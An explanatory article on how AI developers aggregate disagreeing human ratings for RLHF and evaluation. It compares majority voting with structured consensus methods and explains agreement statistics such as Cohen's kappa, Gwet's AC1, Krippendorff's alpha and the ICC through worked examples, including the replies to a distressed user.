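# Structured expert consensus methods for resolving disagreement in AI feedback data

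## How AI feedback is collected and what becomes of disagreement

Developers train and test large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgments of what the models write. These people, called raters, often disagree. Developers then usually reduce their answers to one label by majority vote, by averaging, or with a latent-label model, which is a statistical method that assumes each response has one hidden true label and infers it from the raters' answers and their estimated error rates. Medicine and forecasting have other procedures for experts who disagree, called consensus methods. Typically, a panel rates the same questions more than once, and between ratings its members learn how the others judged.

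Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training on human judgments. The online RLHF Book traces it to problems that are hard to specify. A computer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but it has no such check for which poem is better or which tone is kinder. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives these as cases for using preferences instead.

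In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that his partner has left, he hasn't slept for days, and he can't see the point of anything. Response A acknowledges how bad the week has been, asks him directly whether he is thinking of hurting himself, and offers to keep talking. Response B offers one sentence of sympathy, gives him the number of a crisis line, and urges him to call it now. Of five raters, three prefer A and two strongly prefer B.

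### The forms a judgment takes

An item is the response or pair of responses that a rater judges, and a disputed item is one on which raters give materially different judgments. The most common form of feedback is the comparison, in which a rater sees two responses and says which is better. Some developers use a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater who thought the two responses were equally good still had to favor one.

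Raters can also score each response by itself. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, three to five raters scored the overall helpfulness of every response from 1 to 5. Subtracting one response's score from another's can then give a preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treated a gap of one point between two responses as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

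Another method is the rubric check, in which raters judge a response against written criteria. Researchers at DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, interprets that design as treating a violation as an objective fact that raters detect. For the man at two in the morning, a rubric might include the criteria "asks about immediate danger" and "gives a crisis contact". Response A meets the first but not the second, and Response B does the reverse. The five raters would probably agree on whether each response meets each criterion, but they would still disagree about which criterion matters more.

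Much of this detail disappears before training. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and stores the scores separately. "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" then become the same data point. Meta kept some of the difference in Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap in reward for strongly preferred responses, but the Llama 3 team dropped this requirement after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

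Similar judgments serve for testing. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, for instance, evaluates models by asking people which of two responses they prefer.

### From five raters to one trained model

Suppose the developer takes the majority vote on the example. A becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one, and the pair goes to train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to score AI responses. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a given message and response. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

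P(A > B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A > B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and a single reward has no meaning by itself. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation. Other models of preference are possible, but this one worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

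Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as it can across the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when A leads by 2 and 0.02 when A leads by 4. With only the majority label "A", the loss keeps shrinking as the lead grows, so training pushes the model toward certainty that A is better. If the developer had entered all five votes as separate training examples, the combined loss would be lowest where σ equals three fifths, the share of votes for A, which is a lead of about 0.41. Training on scores can also hide disagreement, because a reward model that learns to predict scores usually minimises squared error, which is smallest at the mean. If three raters give B a 2 and two give it a 5, the target is 3.2, even though no rater gave that score.

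That calculation covers one item in isolation, but a real reward model generalises across thousands. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models on two datasets, once on aggregated labels and once on every rater's answer, and tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. The HelpSteer2 model trained on aggregated scores placed the chosen and rejected responses 1.57 points apart on average where raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart where raters had significantly preferred opposite responses. Training on every rater's answer still did not properly separate the agreed items from the disputed ones. On the other dataset, MultiPref, it lowered the average probability that the chosen response would win from 0.79 to 0.67 on items where raters had agreed, so the model became less sure of the easy cases too.

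Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself, to make this quantity large:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the language model in training, x is a user's message, y is the model's response, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over many messages. The second term is a penalty, in which D_KL measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the penalty's strength. If replies like A earn the higher reward, the model will tend to answer distressed users in A's manner, and users will see no sign of the two votes for B. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses, but the same label still determines which response is which.

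### Why raters disagree

Disputed items are common. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different responses in about 39 percent of MultiPref's comparisons and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, even after setting aside those where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out its most disputed samples, and the researchers put them back to study them.

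Some disagreement comes from careless mistakes. For example, a rater near the end of a long shift might skim past the question about self-harm in response A or click the wrong button.

A second cause of disagreement is missing information or unclear instructions. The raters in the example do not know which country the man lives in, so they cannot tell whether B's number would work for him. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably wonder whether to judge this by company policy, the community's view or their own.

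The third is a difference in standards, meaning raters' own views of what makes a response good or acceptable. Two raters can read everything and make no mistakes but still disagree. One believes any reply to a message like this must give a crisis number, while the other thinks a number given after one sentence feels dismissive.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) use "noise" to mean unwanted variation that hides the true label. It comes from slips and unclear instructions, and better instructions or a second look can reduce it. They call disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience "signal" and argue that developers should keep it. Majority voting and tie-breaking raters treat both kinds alike, because both procedures assume that disagreement obscures a single true label.

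In the disputed items that Zhang and colleagues examined, differences over length played a part in 38 percent of cases in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Underspecified requests played a part in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in a response, which one rater may catch and another miss or forgive, in 14 and 24 percent. A single item could have several causes. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the items themselves, so the shares are informed guesses about the raters' reasons. The shares also depend heavily on the mix of requests. Refusals on safety grounds figured in 16 percent of the disputed MultiPref items and in none of the HelpSteer2 items. A dataset full of messages from distressed users would have a different mix of causes, which would need to be measured separately.

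### What a consensus method is

A consensus method is a procedure with fixed steps for collecting, sharing and revising expert judgments. The raters are called panellists, and a round is one complete pass in which every panellist rates the items. In the Delphi method, panellists rate anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and rate again. In the nominal group technique, they attend a structured meeting but vote in private. In the RAND/UCLA method, which researchers developed for medical procedures, panellists score how far benefits outweigh harms in each of a series of described cases.

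The fixed steps are meant to prevent common problems with ordinary meetings. Jones and Hunter (1995), in *Qualitative Research*, an introduction to these methods for health researchers, note that one person or a coalition commonly dominates a committee, and that people are slow to retract an opinion they have stated in public, even a false one. If the five raters discuss their disagreement on a call, the two who feel strongly about crisis numbers may sway the other three, or a senior clinician may decide the outcome by speaking first.

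Medicine uses consensus methods when evidence is thin or contradictory, and sometimes when evidence is plentiful but people must still agree on what to do. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists classifying the type or severity of a disease among the uses of these methods, which is close to what a rater does with an AI response. Simple adjudication, in which discussion or another expert's decision settles a disputed item, is more limited. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a step within another study, as when two reviewers compare notes and a third breaks ties, and excludes it from its guidance. Much of what AI developers might call reaching consensus is simple adjudication.

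Jones and Hunter distinguish a panellist's agreement with a statement from panellists' agreement with each other. Suppose four panels of five people each score the statement "Response B is an acceptable reply to this message" from 1 (total disagreement) to 9 (total agreement). They might answer as follows.

| Scores | Median | Agreement with the statement | Agreement among panellists |
|---|---|---|---|
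| 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | High | High |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | Low | High |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Undecided | Complete |
| 1, 1, 5, 9, 9 | 5 | Undecided on paper | Very low |

The second panel rejects the statement, and its members nearly agree with one another. The third and fourth have the same median, but one is made up of five unsure people and the other mostly of people with firm, opposing views. Researchers usually report the median to show agreement with the statement and a measure of spread to show agreement among the panelists, often the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores). *A multi-stage approach to support timely health policy decisions during crisis*, which proposes a faster Delphi procedure, counts a median of 7 or more as agreement with a statement and 3 or less as disagreement, and defines consensus separately. An ordinary training label records only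 the first kind of agreement, so a five-to-zero vote and a three-to-two vote both become "A".

### What would make a label better

Counting errors against an answer key would show whether such a procedure gives better labels than majority vote or a latent-label model. But there is no key for the man at two in the morning, and a real user in his place receives only one reply, so nobody learns how the other reply would have affected them. Consensus cannot replace an answer key. *Consensus methods* (Fink, Kosecoff and colleagues, 1984) gives the main purpose of these methods as defining levels of agreement on controversial subjects, which is a much more modest aim than finding the truth about them, and Jones and Hunter warn that a panel may arrive at "collective ignorance rather than wisdom".

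What makes a label "better" depends on why the developer asked the raters, and Coyne distinguishes three reasons. First, raters may be extending the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to look at, which is how OpenAI described InstructGPT. A better label is then one the developer would have given, and a panel helps mainly where the developer has not made up its mind. Second, raters may be supplying evidence, and the value of a panel then depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is whether a reply like B puts people off seeking help, clinicians who share what they know might well get closer to the answer than five separate ratings would. But when the developer wants to know what the public finds acceptable, a 60 to 40 split is the finding, and a panel that reached unanimity through discussion would have erased it. Third, raters may hold a kind of authority as representatives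 of the people the system will affect. A good label is then one that came from the right people by a fair procedure, and expertise may not be what qualifies them.

Reliability is the extent to which other raters, or the same raters on another day, would reproduce a rating. It is easier to check than any of these, and the easiest to mistake for them. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by type of violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. They succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger.

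## Measuring agreement between raters

Percent agreement is the simplest measure of reliability. For two raters, it is the share of items they labeled the same way. For a larger group, agreement on each item is the share of rater pairs who gave it the same label, and the figure for the dataset is the average over all items. The five raters who split three to two over the replies to the distressed man form ten pairs. Three pairs agree on A and one agrees on B, so agreement on that item is 40 percent.

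Percent agreement is hard to interpret because raters agree some of the time even if they pay no attention to the responses. Two people who toss coins to choose between "harmful" and "safe" will agree on about half the items. If each marks nine responses in ten as safe, at random, they will agree on 82 percent, as Vach and Gerke calculate in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023). A developer who saw only the percentage could not tell these two from a pair of careful raters. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, also point out that agreement gets harder as the number of labels grows, so percentages from different rating tasks aren't comparable.

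### Correcting for chance

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which rescales percent agreement so that chance agreement counts as zero:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen estimated P_e from how often each rater used each label. If one rater marks 50 percent of responses harmful and the other marks 40 percent, they would both say "harmful" by chance on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of items and both say "safe" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent, so P_e is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

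Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters, while Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, works for more. Fleiss' kappa calculates P_o from pairs of raters, as in the five-rater example, and estimates P_e from everyone's pooled labels. It requires the same number of ratings for every item.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to pool the raters' labels when estimating chance agreement (P_e). *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, gives an example in which two raters agree on 75 of 100 subjects, but one uses the first category 55 times and the other uses it 40 times. Cohen's method gives a P_e of 0.49 and a kappa of 0.51, while pooling the labels gives 0.501 and 0.499. The difference is tiny here, but Hayes and Krippendorff object that Cohen's formula corrects less for chance when raters use the categories at different rates, so a systematic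 difference between raters can raise kappa.

Both kappas treat every disagreement as equally bad. That suits labels like "harmful" and "safe", but on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, again for two raters, gives partial credit when ratings are close. With linear weights, a one-point gap counts a quarter as much as a four-point gap, and with quadratic weights it counts a sixteenth as much. The same ratings can therefore produce different kappas, so a published figure means little unless the paper also states the weights.

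### When one label is rare

Suppose two raters judge 100 responses as harmful or safe and agree on 90 of them. In a balanced set, they both call 45 harmful and 45 safe, and the ten disagreements split five each way. Each rater has marked half the responses harmful, so P_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Suppose instead that harmful responses are rare. Both raters call 5 responses harmful and 85 safe, and they disagree on 10, as before. Each rater marks 10 percent of the responses harmful, so P_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa falls by nearly half, to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, even though the raters agree just as often.

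Lopsided labels like these are common in AI safety work. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa can be low even when judges usually agree, as on a question about refusals to which nearly every answer is "no". In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was exactly 0.000 on some subsets because one rater gave every item the dominant label.

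Gwet regards this as a fault in kappa and proposed a replacement, AC1. His complaint is that Cohen's P_e describes raters who label every item without regard to its content, and real raters don't behave like that. Gwet instead imagines raters who know the answer to most items and toss a coin on the rest. When a coin is involved, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe which items the raters guessed, so he estimates the share from the balance of the labels, on the reasoning that an even split may be a sign of guessing. With two labels, this gives

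P_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items that the raters mark harmful. The rest of the formula is the same as kappa's. In the balanced set P_e is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In the lopsided set P_e is only 0.18, and AC1 is 0.88.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend using AC1 in every case. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, agreement was 84 percent, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. They thought the kappa was absurd, but their own counts give a fairly good reason for it. One evaluator put no trials in the rare "community" category and the others put four and six there, so the three never agreed unanimously that a trial belonged in it.

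Vach and Gerke argue against AC1. They show that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent raters with the same habits would *disagree*, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For any fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though lopsided labels make chance agreement easier. Their worst case is a concern for anyone labelling harmful content. Adapted to that task, two raters each flag 10 of 100 responses, never the same one, and agree that the other 80 are safe. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

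AC1 does have an advantage in small samples. When harmful responses are rare, kappa depends on a few items and varies widely; the 95 percent confidence interval on the kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample. The paper also stresses that "chance" agreement is derived from a model of how raters would label items if they had no real basis for agreeing, rather than observed. Cohen and Gwet chose different models.

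For safety data, Vach and Gerke seem to have the better argument, because developers usually collect these labels to find the few harmful responses. In the lopsided set, the two raters flagged 15 responses between them, but both flagged only 5 of these. The kappa of 0.44 gives some indication of this disagreement, while the AC1 of 0.88 would wrongly reassure a developer. Publishing the four counts (both harmful, both safe, and the disagreements in each direction) would be better than publishing either coefficient, since readers could then calculate whichever one they trust.

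### Scores and strictness

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. In *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability* (2011), Klaus Krippendorff gives it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. The researcher decides how to measure the disagreement between two ratings. For unordered labels, the disagreement is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for scores it is usually the squared difference.

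Krippendorff's alpha can change a great deal depending on whether scores are treated as ranks or as unrelated labels. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five raters who read newspaper articles about an election and scored the challenger's chances from 0 (sure to lose) to 3 (likely to win). Alpha was 0.76 when they treated the scores as ranks and 0.48 when they treated them as unrelated labels, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart. Alpha also works when some ratings are missing. The five raters supplied only 159 of 200 possible scores. Missing ratings are typical of AI feedback too, because each rater usually sees a fraction of the items.

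Alpha falls sharply when one rater is stricter than another. Suppose one rater gives ten responses a 4 and another gives all ten a 2, so they never rank two responses in opposite order. Every item has a squared difference of 4, so D_o is 4. Of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty scores, 100 differ, so D_e is 4 × 100/190, or about 2.1. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.1, or about −0.9, far below the 0 expected by chance.

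That example is extreme because neither rater ranks any response above another. In a milder version, the lenient rater gives five responses a 5 and the other five a 3, while the strict rater gives the first five a 3 and the others a 1. The raters now agree completely about which responses are better, but alpha is still only 0.05.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) lets researchers choose whether differences in rater strictness count as disagreement. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists six common versions, some of which measure absolute agreement and others only consistency. In the milder example, an absolute-agreement version gives 0.36 and a consistency version gives a perfect 1, so an ICC means little unless its version is reported.

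The versions also differ in whether they describe a single rater or the average of several, which is always more reproducible when the ICC is above zero. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rating AI mental health responses reached a single-rater ICC of roughly 0.30 at best. At 0.30, the standard formula gives 0.68 for the average of five such raters and 0.81 for the average of ten. A developer can therefore get a respectable ICC by hiring more raters, even if any two of them agree no more than before. The average will be stable even if the raters are split into two camps and it falls between them.

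| Ratings | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered labels, two raters | Cohen's kappa | Low when one label is rare |
| Unordered labels, three or more raters | Fleiss' kappa | Needs equal numbers of ratings per item |
| Ordered scores, two raters | Weighted kappa | Depends on the weights |
| Any type, any number of raters, gaps allowed | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on how disagreement is measured |
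| Numerical scores, two or more raters | ICC | Depends on the version |

### Whether comparisons help

Asking raters to compare two responses should remove the effect of differences in strictness. If a strict rater takes two points off every response, the deductions cancel when that rater compares two of them. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons when the developer only wants to know which response is better.

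If a developer wants to know whether a response is acceptable, asking raters which of two responses is better can hide disagreement. One clinician might think both replies to a distressed man are dangerous and another might think both are fine, but if they prefer the same reply, the comparison will record perfect agreement.

Comparisons also don't resolve disagreement between raters who care about different things, which may be the larger problem. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of AI responses, with two people judging each pair. The raters scored each response alone from 1 to 5 and also compared the two directly. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the comparisons, which also recorded how much better the preferred response was. Because those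 scales differ, the researchers also worked out which response each rater's separate scores favoured. Agreement on the favoured response was 0.38 from the scores and 0.40 from the direct comparisons. If differences in strictness between raters had been the main problem, comparing should have helped more than that. However, the instructions deliberately left "quality" vague, so raters had plenty of room to disagree about what it meant.

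The raters also often disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the two raters were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, where 1 would be a complete match. A kappa therefore depends on the raters and how they were asked, as well as on the responses they rated.

### How high is high enough

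Researchers usually judge the result against a published scale. Landis and Koch published the most popular one in 1977. Cicchetti published another for clinical assessments in 1994, and Krippendorff has his own rule for alpha.

| Scale | Bands |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, 0.81–1 almost perfect |
| Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
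| Krippendorff | below 0.667 too unreliable to use, 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions only, 0.80 and above reliable |

Landis and Koch call an agreement coefficient of 0.65 "substantial" and Cicchetti calls it "good", but Krippendorff would discard the data. There is little evidence to settle which reading is right. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, though they still recommended them as a guide. Cicchetti offered his as rules of thumb. None of these scales was based on measurements of how much a given level of disagreement harms a reward model.

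The scales also don't account for how common each label is. The agreement between the two raters who matched on 90 of 100 responses counts as "substantial" on the balanced set but only "moderate" on the lopsided one. Switching to AC1 would raise it to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to applying the scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch devised it for kappa and AC1 usually gives higher numbers.

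Sampling error makes a sharp cutoff even harder to defend. In the election example, the 95 percent confidence interval for an alpha of 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated about a 95 percent chance that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1 percent chance that it was below 0.70, so whether the ratings look reliable enough depends on which minimum is used. For them, the important question is how much unreliability the intended use can tolerate. James reports a proposal to drop universal cutoffs and compare the agreement figure with the one from a repeat of the same task, which seems more sensible for subjective judgments.

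In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology. They found that papers often left out agreement values, especially when the ratings served to evaluate models. To check the audit, human experts hand-coded what a sample of the papers reported about their raters. The alpha between the experts was 0.585, which is below Krippendorff's minimum.

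### When the threshold becomes a target

In *PsyGUARD*, Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) built a dataset for detecting suicide risk in messages to online counselling services. Three final-year psychology students sorted Chinese messages into 11 categories, such as "suicidal plan" and "passive suicidal ideation". On three trial batches, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57. The students and the project's experts then discussed the disputed messages and revised the categories. On the next five batches, kappa was between 0.74 and 0.82.

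The main work covered 27 batches of 500 messages each. The researchers planned to reject any batch with a kappa below 0.6 and return the whole batch to the raters for revision until kappa exceeded 0.6. They report values above 0.7 for all 27 batches, so they may never have had to apply the rule. Such a rule creates bad incentives, even though it looks like ordinary quality control.

A returned batch would probably contain some slips, and correcting them would improve the labels. But it would also contain messages that the raters understood differently. The PsyGUARD guidelines classify a message saying that being alive is fine and dying doesn't matter as "irrelevant", but "I'm better off dead" as passive suicidal ideation. A rater could reasonably think that the first message also deserves a counsellor's attention. When the raters have to go through 500 messages again to reach a target kappa,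 the quickest solution is for that rater to stop objecting. Kappa rises whether the rater has changed their mind or given up, and the dataset looks the same either way.

Deleting disputed items is another way to reach an agreement target. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items on which raters were three or more points apart, roughly a tenth of the data, which raised weighted kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for single scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. They describe the remaining data as high quality, but removing the largest disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so the increase is not evidence that the remaining labels are right. A reward model trained on the filtered set would also have no examples of the cases that people found hardest.

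### What a reliability figure can show

A high kappa, alpha or ICC from independent raters is evidence that similar raters with the same instructions would produce similar labels. This matters because a label that depends on who assigns it is a poor basis for training. But raters who agree may all be wrong. If a rubric told them to mark every message containing the word "die" as high risk, they could reach a kappa of 1 while flagging someone who says they'd die to see a film and missing someone who says goodbye to their family without using the word.

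The evidence depends on the raters working separately. Hayes and Krippendorff require that different people repeat the task independently, from common instructions, and that a researcher could find similar people elsewhere. Ratings made after discussion are not independent. Suppose the five raters discuss the distressed man and the two who preferred B give way. Agreement on the item rises from 40 to 100 percent. It would also have risen to 100 percent if the three who preferred A had given way, but B would then be labeled "better". A rise in kappa after discussion is therefore weak evidence that the labels have improved.

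The increase in the PsyGUARD trials is somewhat stronger evidence, because the students rated new messages independently after their discussion. But the clearer categories may have helped, or the three students may have learned each other's habits. Giving the revised guidelines to three new raters who missed the discussions would help to distinguish these explanations. When a panel settles labels together, it in effect becomes a single rater, and the corresponding test is kappa between panels that judge the same items separately. A developer can at least report agreement from before the discussion, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* does.

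A low figure doesn't show why raters disagree either. The kappa of 0.44 on the lopsided set could come from accidental errors, an unclear rubric or a real difference in standards.

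## Finding out why the raters disagree

Five checks can help a developer tell whether raters disagree because of slips, unclear instructions or different standards. They run roughly from least to most effort. The order matters because interviewing a clinician about her views is of little use if she would score the same response differently the next day.

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
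| Show raters some items again | One rater often contradicts their own earlier scores | Slips, or no settled view |
| | Many raters contradict themselves on the same item | An unclear item |
| Plant easy items and look at work patterns | A rater misses obvious failures | Carelessness |
| Compare raters' average scores | One rater scores lower throughout but ranks items the same way | Strictness |
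| Clarify the rubric and rate again | Agreement rises on new items | Unclear instructions |
| Ask for reasons | Raters give steady but conflicting reasons | Different standards |

### Whether raters agree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items. At least 20 other items should separate an item from its repeat, preferably with a break between sessions, so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which requires 300 to 400 items each at a 5 percent repeat rate. In their example, repeats add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each. On a five-point scale, they count a change of one point as consistent and a change of three or more as inconsistent.

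A developer can then compare how often raters agree with themselves and with each other. Suppose all raters share the same standard but answer one yes-or-no question in ten wrong, at random. A rater will match their own earlier answer 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two raters will match each other just as often. If raters match themselves on 82 percent of items but each other on only 60 percent, random errors can't explain the gap.

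Raters sometimes contradict themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical response from the same model at least 15 points apart. In 25 of these, including the greeting, they judged that the rater had no real opinion. In 14, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot about something ambiguous, such as a noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed only four to confusion or inattention.

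Those are the researchers' interpretations. The 44 cases don't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers began with the contradictions. The researchers also counted 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 similar pairs, but only 65 of those 136 involved the same response to the same message. In the others, the rater may have had a good reason to change the score.

Asking raters to rate the same item again does not reveal one important kind of disagreement, where raters interpret a criterion differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass every consistency test.

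### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping raters who do badly can change the majority label. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the label between harmful and not harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

PluriHarms raters never saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers estimated inconsistency from how widely each rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided this variation by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores, then split the raters at the median into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. To simulate a small labelling project, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing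 from the consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

The researchers don't give a total for those counts, so it is unclear which comparison the 18.6 percent figure describes. It could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or 28 (the two counts combined) of about 150. They also don't report what happens with a random half of the raters. That would probably have flipped some labels too, since a majority among five people is unstable on a borderline prompt.

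The measure itself is a bigger problem, because it treats variation in scores within a theme as inconsistency. A rater who scores a worried question about self-harm at 20 and a request for methods at 95 counts as less consistent than one who scores every mention of self-harm at 95, but may well be more careful. The "consistent" half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter mostly removes lenient raters. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels, but it could just as well reflect a difference in standards, which the filter would remove as if it were noise. They leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

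### Careless and hurried work

Planted items with an obvious answer test attention more directly. Some responses in PRISM repeated the user's message word for word, and one rater scored such a response at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. Including a few of these responses among the ordinary items would help show which raters are reading what they score.

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend reviewing unusually fast answers, but speed may be a poor guide. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for mixed and unclear cases. Software recorded the time of every label. Over about ten weeks, agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh.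 (This version of kappa assumes that raters choosing by chance would use every label equally often.)

The students did get faster, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But they sped up most early on, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most steeply after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

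Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected two students of labelling without much thought, because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. This is weak evidence, because with the dataset's overall mix of labels, tweets in random order would give runs of about 1.6 even if every label were right.

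The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly, and they recommend a set period for finishing each batch.

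But a kappa of 0.98 is suspiciously high for a task this subjective. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but three people who stay within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets may have been sitting together, and the researchers did not test whether they talked. The later batches had both longer gaps and lower agreement, so fatigue could explain part of the difference. Scheduling raters together might raise kappa while making their labels less independent, and kappa is useful only if raters label independently.

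### When one rater is stricter

The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues illustrate the remaining checks well. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 responses from four AI models. Three psychiatrists calibrated for 90 minutes by reviewing the scales, practising on other examples and discussing their differences. Each then independently rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

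| Factor | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, B | Mean, C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
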